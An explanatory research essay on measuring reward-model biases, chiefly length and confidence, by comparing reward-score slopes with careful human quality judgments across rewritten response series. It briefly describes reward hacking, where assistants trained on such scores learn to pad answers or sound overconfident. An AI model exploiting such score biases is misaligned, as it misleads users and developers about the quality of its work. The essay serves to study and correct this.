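# Comparing how fast a reward model's score rises with a feature and how fast human-judged quality rises

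## What is compared, and why it is a fallback

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of a response to a prompt as a single number. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train an assistant until its responses score well, or to pick the best of several drafts, without needing a human to judge every response. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its weakness is that the score only estimates quality. If the score also rises with something else, training teaches the assistant to produce more of it, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

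Length is the best-known example of a feature that raises a reward model's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between length and score from the first uses of reward models with language models to current reward models. Assistants that learn from such scores tend to write longer responses. It is hard to tell whether this is a fault, because a longer answer is often a better one. One way to check is to compare how fast the score rises as responses get longer with how fast quality rises when careful human judges rate the same responses. The same comparison applies to other features, such as the number of specific claims or the confidence of the tone. It is a fallback for when a cleaner experiment is not available, and even equal rates do not prove that the feature's effect on the score is acceptable.

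### Where the scores come from

Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses. For example, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with a language model that offered two responses at each turn, and choose the more helpful and honest one. The workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Each remaining comparison therefore recorded which response won, but not by how much or why.

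To get from wins to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

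Here r is the reward model's score. The probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins is e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the difference in score, r(A) − r(B), is the logarithm of the odds that a judge would choose A, or the log-odds. A gap of 0 means A has an even chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only gaps have meaning, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

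To build the reward model, a developer typically takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, and trains the whole network to make the human choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss over those pairs is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the shorter. Training pushes the gap towards that figure whether the raters chose the longer answers for their content or because they looked thorough.

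*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge on the true reward up to an additive constant. Here "true reward" means whatever produced the raters' choices, so the proof guarantees that the scores match the raters' preferences but does not show how well the raters judged. Bai and colleagues tested this match by plotting how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response against the size of the score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness choices were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues were less confident in the raters' judgment. They did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and they noticed that workers often preferred responses containing web links that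 did not work.

### Sensitivities that a designer does not endorse

A reward model is sensitive to a feature if its score changes when the feature changes. Any useful reward model is sensitive to many features, including correctness. A designer endorses a sensitivity if, on reflection, they want responses to score higher because of the feature and would be content for an assistant to produce more of it as a result. Designers clearly would not endorse sensitivity to redundant whitespace, which Lamparth and colleagues list among the documented biases of reward models, because they don't want an assistant to learn to add blank lines.

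Published methods often decide whether a feature is a bias by asking whether it has anything to do with quality. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to describe in words what a reward model responds to, then collect as candidate biases the descriptions that appear unrelated to substantive quality. Lamparth and colleagues define the distinction formally. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. They add that a feature such as length, which carries some information about quality, may well count as structurally relevant. The two-way label is then of little use to a designer who accepts that length matters but suspects that the reward model gives it too much weight.

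### The stronger test, and where it breaks down

If a designer can change a feature without changing quality, they can test the reward model directly by making the change and checking whether the score moves. Any movement is unwanted. *SteerRM* (2026) does this for Markdown, the light markup that produces headings and bullet points, by subtracting the score of a plain-text response from the score of a Markdown version with the same content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) extends the idea to a range of biases, changing attributes that are irrelevant to the task while trying to preserve task-relevant quality.

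School mathematics allows something close to this even for length. For each problem in a set of grade-school questions, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, generated a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. None of the five reward models in the study did so. An older model favoured verbose solutions, while several newer ones penalised them. Fein and colleagues describe their target as "not global length neutrality" but the absence of length-driven differences when correctness is fixed. However, the design fixes only correctness, not other aspects of quality. A reader with a simple problem to solve may well find 477 words worse than 171, so a model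 that scores the verbose solution lower is not obviously wrong.

Ordinary questions offer no such way to change length alone, because added words usually carry information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it grew with word count. With the language model GPT-4 as judge, detailed responses beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues also pasted the same response three times over, which added length but no information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. The judge was an AI, so the exact rates may not carry over to people.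 But the same problem probably arises with human judges: extra words either inform the reader, which improves the response, or waste the reader's time, which makes it worse.

Deliberately padding an answer also tends to add content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with two answers about exercise. The short one mentions cardiovascular health, muscles and stress. The long one, meant as a wordier equivalent, also names jogging and cycling, specifies at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions the hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred it could be responding to those facts rather than to its length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had the reverse problem. The AI output made to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of its pairs, and human judges picked it in 66.9% of comparisons. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse which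 was longer and had returning judges compare the pairs again. They concluded that even this could not separate length bias from substantive quality, since longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an output to a word count may change more than its length.

Adding detail to a response changes what the response asserts. Each specific claim is true or false, and relevant or irrelevant, so there is no neutral claim to add. Removing claims doesn't avoid the problem, because it makes the response vague, and Bharadwaj and colleagues count a preference for vague responses as a separate bias.

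Confidence has a similar problem, because a confident tone is right when the claim is well supported. According to Fein and colleagues, a reward model that is competent at a task should score a correct answer stated directly highest, followed by a correct answer with a hedge, an incorrect answer with a hedge, and an incorrect answer stated directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly defines confidence bias as a preference for assertive language even when the confidence does not reflect correctness. A test that made every response more confident and required unchanged scores would therefore fail a model that rightly raised the scores of correct answers and lowered those of incorrect ones.

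### The fallback criterion

A designer who cannot hold quality constant while varying a feature can instead measure how quality changes with the feature. A sensitivity is suspect if the reward model's score rises faster with the feature than careful human judgments of quality do, over the same responses and on a common scale. "Careful" means that the judges have the time and knowledge to check what a response claims. A reward model already imitates quick choices like those of the crowdworkers above, so comparing it with more of them would mainly test whether the training had worked.

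A reward model scores two answers to the same question. The first is 100 words long and scores 1.0. The second adds 100 words of explanation to the first and scores 1.8. The reward slope is the change in score per added unit of the feature, which here is length, so it is 0.8 per 100 words. Careful judges rate the second answer 0.5 higher than the first, after their ratings are converted to the reward model's scale. The quality slope, the change in human-judged quality per added unit of the feature, is therefore 0.5 per 100 words. The excess slope is the reward slope minus the quality slope, or 0.3 per 100 words. In log-odds terms, the judges' gap corresponds to choosing the longer answer 62% of the time, and the reward model's gap to choosing it 69% of the time.

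Even an excess of seven percentage points adds up when answers differ greatly in length. Suppose one answer is 300 words longer than its rival, and the judges rate it 0.6 lower overall. A reward model that agrees with them on everything except the value of length gives the extra words 0.9 more than the judges do, so it scores the worse answer 0.3 higher. This assumes that the slopes are constant, which they often are not. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that score rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly among the longest. A slope should therefore be reported with the range over which it was measured.

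A positive reward slope can be justified. In the example, the judges would also give 0.5 of the 0.8. A reward model with a slope of zero would score the fuller answer no higher than the thinner one, and its excess slope of −0.5 would be a larger error than the original 0.3. Methods that reduce the slope sometimes overshoot in this way. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which two methods for weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy in predicting human preferences, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

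The rival standard is a reward slope of zero. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat the score as the sum of a true reward and a bias term that depends only on a feature such as length. They estimate the bias from the average score of responses of similar length, and subtract it. This works only if the true reward does not vary with length on average, which they assume. The assumption sets the quality slope to zero, so the whole reward slope counts as excess. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, the correction raised the results of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. This is good evidence that much of the credit those models gave for length was undeserved, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because a correction can improve average results while removing some credit that longer answers deserved.

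The closest published criterion to the fallback comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measure how often a model favours a response with some feature exaggerated and hold that this rate should ideally be close to the rate at which people favour it. The human rate matters because a model can favour a feature very often and still mostly agree with people. The models in their study favoured the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. The slope criterion requires more than matching rates, because it also counts how far one version scores above the other. That margin affects training. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different assistants.

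The designer first prepares a graded series, several versions of one response that contain increasing amounts of the feature. For length, there are two: a padding series, which adds words but no information, and a content series, in which each longer version adds real information. The reward model scores every version, and careful judges rate them without seeing the scores. To put scores and ratings on one scale, the designer expresses each as a multiple of the gain from a reference improvement, a change that everyone agrees is better, such as correcting a factual error. The designer then estimates the two slopes and their difference, allowing for sampling error, and looks for a plateau, a range over which more of the feature brings no quality gain large enough to matter. The designer decides whether to correct the reward model only after allowing for shared bias, a tendency of the human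 raters to overvalue the feature as the reward model does, which Zhao and colleagues report for length. All the measurements come from an audit set, a fixed collection of responses, and an assistant trained on the scores may write rather different ones.

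## Writing responses that contain more or less of the feature

To estimate a slope, a designer needs responses that differ in the feature. They can collect responses that already differ, or take one response and rewrite it to contain more or less of the feature. Collected responses are realistic because assistants wrote them, but they also differ in other ways. If the feature is length, for example, the longer answers may come from harder questions or from a more capable model. Rewriting one answer keeps the question and the starting content the same, but the rewriter, usually a language model, tends to change more than the designer asked for.

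### Natural responses and deliberate rewrites

The simplest estimate from natural responses is the average score of those that have an attribute minus the average score of those that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimate and gives the example of a dataset in which the most negative responses also contain more typos. The difference in average score between positive and negative responses then includes the effect of the typos, so a reward model that ignored sentiment could still appear to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind does not remove this bias, and regression can adjust only for the differences a designer has measured.

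In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) describe each response as a point with a content coordinate and a length coordinate. Natural responses lie close to a curve, because assistants write more when they have more to say. A response with the same content as a natural one but three times the length lies off the curve, so a designer who wants one will probably have to write it.

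Ideally, a rewrite would differ from the original response only in the feature, but actual rewrites only approximate this. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls generating such ideal versions intractable and uses language-model rewrites as approximations. Even a small edit can change more than the feature. In an example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the original response is muddled, implying at one point that cattle have wings. The rewriter had to make the response answer the question directly before giving context, so it added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Some of that rise may be due to directness, but the edit also supplied a clear correct answer that the original lacked.

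The same researchers compared ways of instructing the rewriter on 50 pairs of responses. Two language models graded each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it made the intended change and little else. With a plain instruction, one grader gave an average of 9.4 to rewrites that added a behaviour and 8.0 to those that removed one. When a model first picked out the passages that showed the behaviour and the rewriter edited around them, the averages rose to 9.6 and 9.3. This suggests that it is easier to make a graded series by adding to a short response than by cutting a long one, and that a designer who cuts should mark the passages first.

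### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the imperfections cancel. Their method, RATE, works as follows for length:

1. Take a response and label it long or short.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the short one's score from the long one's. Ignore the original.
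5. Average the differences over many responses.

The comparison excludes the original because it is the only text the rewriter has not rewritten. If the rewriter always fixes spelling, comparing the original with the first rewrite measures the effect of length plus the effect of better spelling. Since the rewriter fixes spelling in both rewrites, comparing them measures only the effect of length.

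The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution in both directions, and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. The score is then f(attribute, properties the rewriter leaves alone) + g(properties it disturbs). The average of g is the same for both rewrites, so subtracting their average scores leaves f(long) − f(short).

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the true effect. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A review's first letter should not affect its reward score, so the true effect is about zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which made the review start with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate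 for this review is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly implies a large penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers misspelt more words, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Single rewrites did better in a second test. The researchers treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured how length affected its output. This effect should also be close to zero. They then selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate changed a lot. The single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards but stayed near zero, and the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

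With real reward models, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They print eight randomly chosen length examples. In one, the original is a short, mostly lower-case answer about the controls in shooting games, which scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.007, because most of the gain came from tidying that remained when the answer was shortened again. Over all eight examples, the single-rewrite differences average 0.019 and the double-rewrite differences 0.002. Eight examples are far too few to estimate an effect, and three of the double-rewrite differences are negative, but the single-rewrite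 average is larger, which matches the direction the researchers report.

RATE cancels out the effect of tidying because the rewriter tidies in both directions. It doesn't cancel changes that occur in only one direction. For example, a model may drop facts when it shortens an answer and add facts when it lengthens one. The instruction in these experiments was to change only the answer's length, which didn't specify what the extra words should contain. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of an instruction determines which attribute a rewrite changes. Their estimate for length therefore measures the effect of whatever mix of padding and information GPT-4o added. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to build test pairs for five features, have the same problem with length.

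RATE also compares only two levels of an attribute, but a slope is more informative when it covers several. A designer can keep RATE's main idea by passing every version in a graded series through the rewriter, including the one at the original length. Otherwise the first step in the series will reflect both the change in the feature and the rewriting itself.

### A padding series and a content series

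A single series of responses of increasing length could mix padding and information, as the RATE estimate does. The designer therefore writes two series from the same starting answer, one varying the padding and the other varying the information. Suppose a user asks how to stop a loaf of bread going stale.

| Words | Padding series | Content series |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keep the loaf wrapped at room temperature for two or three days, freeze the rest, and avoid the fridge, where bread goes stale faster. | The same answer. |
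| 200 | Adds an opening that restates the question and an ending that repeats the advice. | Adds the reason to avoid the fridge (starch recrystallises fastest at temperatures just above freezing) and a tip to slice the loaf before freezing it. |
| 400 | Adds a sentence before each tip to announce it and another afterwards to put it in different words. | Adds how paper and plastic wrapping differ, how to refresh a stale loaf in the oven, and what to do about mould. |
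| 800 | Adds a recap after every paragraph and a long general conclusion. | Adds the chemistry of the two kinds of starch, the additives in factory bread, and recipes for stale bread. |

Each version adds to the one above it and removes nothing. The lengths double because extra words may change a reward model's score more in a short answer than in a long one.

In the padding series, careful judges should find that the answers stay equally good or get worse, so if the reward model's score rises, nearly all of the rise is excess. The judges still need to rate the series because a little repetition can help a reader, as the ending that repeats the advice at 200 words might. In the content series, quality and the score should both rise at first. This series can show whether the model overvalues real information, and at what length. The 800-word version is true and on topic, but someone who wants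 fresh bread probably doesn't need to know about factory additives. If the judges rate it no higher than the 400-word version but the reward model scores it higher, the model is rewarding detail beyond the point where it helps.

The two series can also explain an excess slope. In the earlier example, a 100-word answer scored 1.0, and adding 100 words of explanation produced an excess of 0.3. Suppose the padded 200-word version scores 1.3, and judges think it no better or worse than the original. The reward model then gives 0.3 for the extra words alone, which accounts for the whole excess. If the padded version scores 1.0 instead, padding has no effect on the score, and the excess comes from the reward model scoring the explanation too highly. Training an assistant on the first model would reward padding, and training it on the second would reward over-explaining.

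Kim and colleagues also separate length from content, using pairs of responses. Some pairs have the same content at different lengths, like two versions from the padding series, and others have different content at about the same length, like the padded and informative 400-word answers. Two responses count as equally long if both fall in the same one of five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

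They started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response was preferred, and generated about 474,000 variants with the same content and 471,000 with the same length. They then checked whether changing only a response's length reversed a reward model's choice between it and its rival. For 47% of the pairs, most of the same-content variants reversed the choice. This figure would probably be different for preference data in general, because they had selected pairs in which the longer response won.

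Their methods for changing length without changing content are useful for writing a padding series. They include adding filler sentences, adding redundant phrases within a sentence, repeating sentences, and paraphrasing more loosely or tightly. Their changes of format and tone, such as turning prose into bullet points, are better left out of a series meant to measure length, since reward models may respond to formatting separately.

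Their same-length variants are less suitable as a model for a content series because they test whether a reward model detects wrong or different facts. In a response about the musician Billy Joel, for example, one variant changes his fourth studio album to his fifth, and another changes him from still active to retired. A content series needs additions that are true and relevant, so that the amount of information changes but its accuracy does not.

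An assistant's real long answers usually include both padding and information, so their excess slope will probably fall between the slopes of the two series, depending on how much of each they contain.

### Confidence and truth

A graded series for confidence might contain four versions of one claim: "it may have been 1782", "it was probably 1782", "it was 1782" and "it was certainly 1782". Whether each step improves the answer depends on the evidence. If the date is well established, quality should rise up to the plain statement and then level off or dip. If the date is wrong, each step makes the answer worse. If the evidence favours the date but leaves real doubt, "probably" is best.

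The designer therefore needs to vary confidence and truth independently, by writing the same four versions for true claims, false claims and claims that the evidence leaves open. They should also calculate the reward and quality slopes separately for each group. Pooling the groups could produce a quality slope near zero, because the gain from stating true claims firmly would offset the harm from stating false ones firmly. A reward model that ignored confidence would then match the pooled slope even though it misjudged nearly every answer.

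*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a simple version of this design, sorting answers by whether they are right and whether the model flagged uncertainty while reasoning. Its example of a right answer with no flag shows why the designer should judge the truth of each claim separately. Asked which element discovered in 1782 has the symbol Te, the model correctly answers tellurium, but it states just as firmly that the element came from copper ore in the Ural Mountains. It actually came from gold ore in Transylvania. Making the whole response more confident would improve the correct answer but make the false claim about the ore worse.

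The phrases should be ones that assistants really use. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) lists how often various phrases occur, and "I am confident" is about nine times as common as "completely confident". To choose the right phrase for a claim, a designer needs to know how much confidence each one conveys. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of a model's answers that contain it. If a model's answers with "probably" are right 70% of the time, then in that model's responses the word suits claims with about that much support. Readers may understand the word differently, and this will affect their quality ratings.

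Hedges also add words, so responses written to differ in confidence can easily differ in length too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) addressed this by generating explanations for every combination of three confidence levels and three lengths. They found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. With all nine combinations, a designer can compare confidence levels among explanations of similar length.

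### Checking the versions

The designer should check that the feature changed by the intended amount. For length, this means counting the words in each version and estimating the slope from those counts rather than from the requested lengths. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length instructions, found that language models are generally unreliable at following them, especially when asked for long texts. For confidence, people can judge how certain each version sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had crowdworkers sort model responses into weak, moderate and strong certainty. If a group of readers puts two neighboring versions in the same category, the difference between them may be too small to be useful.

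*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses automated checks to test whether a rewrite changed anything besides the intended feature. Each rewrite must keep every number and the same count of negations, add no web addresses, and share a minimum proportion of its content words with the original. A rewrite meant to be wordier must be between 1.15 and 2 times as long as the original, and one that changes hedging must be between 0.95 and 1.4 times as long. The hedging range is too loose for a confidence series if the reward model is sensitive to length, since a hedged version could be 40% longer than the original.

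Shin and Sala warn that a rewrite can pass these checks without preserving what the judges are supposed to assess. In one of their examples, the task was to predict a restaurant reviewer's star rating. The reviewer loves the outside patio and bar, but the shortened version only calls them "nice". The rewrite passed every check even though it made the review less enthusiastic. Rewriting can also make text more positive. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that language models tend to do this, and warns that it could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

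The reliability of an automatic test of meaning depends on the examples used to train it. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether a variant had kept the original content, and it rejected less than 1% of their same-content variants. But they had trained it on those variants, labelling each one by the method that produced it. If padding often added a new claim, the classifier would have learned to treat such additions as the same content.

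Fixed editing rules are more predictable than a language model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use them in *DynaCF* to neutralise formatting, wordiness and tone, but they too concede that some edits may alter useful information. Rules also cannot write the new information that a content series needs. For an audit set of a few hundred responses, it is probably worth having a person list the claims in each version. The list should stay the same throughout a padding series and grow in a content series, where someone should also check each new claim.

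**Is the change larger than the effect of rewording?** An edit that changes the feature also changes the wording, and models can be sensitive to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. For a graded series, the designer can paraphrase each version several times at the same length and measure how much the score changes. If it typically changes by 0.4, rewording alone could explain a rise of 0.3 between two versions of one answer. An average rise of 0.3 over hundreds of answers could still be real, because the effects of rewording should mostly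 cancel out, leaving the effect of the feature.

**Do the versions still look like the assistant's real output?** The rewriting that separates length from content also produces responses that an assistant would rarely write. Kim and colleagues give "We are currently in the present moment" as an example of padding. A reward model might score that sentence low because it is odd, which would reveal little about how the model scores the repetitive but fluent padding that assistants produce. Reber and colleagues met a similar problem when they changed the sentiment of questions that had none. One rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". To avoid this, they used only datasets in which the attribute made sense for every response.

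A designer can check whether the rewrites seem odd by mixing them with real responses of similar length and asking readers to pick them out. If readers can do so easily, the designer should redo the padding using habits from the assistant's own long answers, such as restating the question or closing with a summary. If the score rises with length in both series but falls with length among the assistant's real answers to similar questions, either the real answers differ in some way besides length or the rewrites don't resemble them. The designer should find out which before relying on the slopes.

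## Asking people how much better each version is

Once the designer has a graded series, people have to judge each version. The quality slope from their judgments depends on what they can check, what the designer asks them and how many people judge.

### What makes a judgment careful

Raters need to have, and take, enough time to read both answers. In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers had up to 20 minutes to compare two pieces of AI-written legal work, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through fewer than 500 words in that time, and in a quarter of the pairs one output was at least 962 words longer than the other. Each lawyer compared the same three outputs in three pairs, so they had often read part of the material already. Even so, *JudgmentBench* suggests that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.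 A designer should record how long each judgment takes.

Raters also need to know which claims are true. Suppose that stating a claim firmly makes an answer one point better if the claim is true and one point worse if it is false. Raters who misjudge a quarter of true claims and a quarter of false ones will, on average, give firmness 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points when the claim is true and −0.5 when it is false. Both measured quality slopes are then half what they should be, so a reward model that treated confidence correctly would appear to have an excess slope.

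An error rate of a quarter is realistic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked crowdworkers to research 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and mark each as accurate or not. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The crowdworkers did better only on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences, and the fact-checker was right on 60.5%.

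The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from about 69% to 73%. The gain came from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and raters did no worse on the others. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right but worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The benefit of assistance faded with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate.

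This suggests giving raters sources and quotations but no verdicts, and checking from time to time that these still improve their judgments. Verdicts carry a further risk in an audit. If the fact-checker and the reward model make similar mistakes, raters who defer to the fact-checker will agree with the reward model's mistakes. For a content series, whoever checked the added claims can give raters the sources they used. Sources don't show whether a true detail is useful, so raters also need some expertise to judge, for example, whether someone asking about stale bread would want to read about starch.

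Finally, raters should not know which version is the original or which feature the designer is studying. This is hard to hide when one person rates every version, because someone who reads four increasingly long answers about bread will guess what the study is about. But using the same rater also makes the comparison fairer. Professional translators differ in how harshly they mark, so *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) strongly recommends giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater, so that harshness affects all of them equally. A reasonable compromise is to have one person rate all the versions, but show them one at a time, in random order, with answers to other questions in between.

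### Ratings, choices and rubrics

The most direct way to measure a quality slope is to have raters score each version, say from 1 to 100, and divide the average gain by the number of words added. This measures how much better the longer version is, which is what the designer wants to know. But raters use scales differently, so a 10-point gain from one may mean the same as a 30-point gain from another. Also, an answer already near the top of the scale has little room to improve. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. When one person rates a whole series, the subtraction doesn't change the slope, but the division still makes slopes from different raters easier to compare.

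Ratings also depend on whether people read or hear the responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had some people read pairs of responses and others listen to the same words. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the effect of length was about 40% larger among readers. Both groups also favoured whichever response came second. Raters should therefore receive responses in the same form as users, and the order within each pair should be random.

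In the second format, raters choose the better of two versions. *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to get a slope from these choices by fitting a model in which the log-odds of choosing a response depend on how much longer it is than the other. The slope is in log-odds per added token, which is convenient because differences in reward score are also log-odds.

However, choices record how consistently people prefer a version, which can differ from how much better they think it is. If all 50 raters prefer the version with a typo corrected, the estimated log-odds are infinite, although the improvement is tiny. *JudgmentBench* shows the opposite problem. Its longer output was nearly always the one designed to be better, and lawyers chose the better output in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (962 words or more). The log-odds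 are almost the same, 0.58 and 0.65, but dividing by the gap gives a slope of at least 0.17 per 100 words in the first group and at most 0.07 in the last. The lawyers may have responded to which output was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. A designer who tests only one size of gap could therefore get almost any slope, depending on the size, so the pairs should include both neighbouring and distant versions.

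Comparing answers side by side may also change what people notice. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences such as tone. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared people's scores for responses rated one at a time with their scores for the same responses rated in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because raters attended to different qualities. Users normally see one answer, so rating answers one at a time is probably closer to their experience.

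One advantage of choices is that people agree more when making them than when giving ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.80 and those from ratings 0.70. But comparisons alone gave no fixed scale, so the researchers set one using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. If this carries over to text, a designer with enough money should collect both comparisons and ratings.

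In the third format, raters mark each answer against a list of criteria, or rubric. *JudgmentBench* tested this with the same pool of lawyers. Rubric scores put the better output ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half, against 66.9% for direct choices. Rubric scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes per output, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A follow-up experiment by the same researchers suggests that some of the advantage of direct choices may come from a preference for length, so these figures don't show that the rubrics were worse at measuring quality.

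A rubric largely fixes the slope in advance. If it lists five facts about storing bread, the score rises as a content series adds those facts and stops rising when they run out, even if the next fact is useful. The score stays flat across a padding series unless a criterion penalises repetition. A rubric therefore works better as a check on the other formats than as the main measure. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) uses one this way for clinical answers. The answers that won pairwise comparisons tended to be longer but did not reliably score higher on the safety-critical criteria. A designer who finds that pattern should examine what the extra words contributed.

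### Stated and revealed weights

Asking raters how much the extra length improved an answer would be quicker, but what people say they value can differ from what they reward. The weight someone says they give a feature is their stated weight, and the weight estimated from their ratings is their revealed weight.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two in PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held several conversations, in each of which up to four language models answered their opening prompt, and scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers measured 12 features of 29,347 answers and fitted this regression:

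rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error.

The conversation effect absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt share, including the difficulty of the question and the leniency of the rater. The weights therefore come from differences between the ratings one person gave to different responses to the same prompt. The model and position effects account for some models being better overall and for where a response appeared on the screen.

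Length had the largest weight, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. The researchers used the logarithm of the word count, so in their model going from 50 words to 100 adds as many points as going from 400 to 800. The weight of length was 1.68 points higher for controversial topics than for unguided conversations, and it was also higher for longer prompts. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, it was only 1.84.

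These revealed weights differ from the quality slope that an audit needs because the longer answers probably contained more information, the regression included no measure of their correctness, and the raters were crowdworkers in short sessions. A graded series rated by careful judges also produces a revealed weight, but its designer knows what the extra words contain.

Participants' relative ranking of the seven surveyed attributes had no detectable relation to the weight they gave length. But participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The link may be stronger than measured, because their automatic coding missed roughly four-fifths of such requests.

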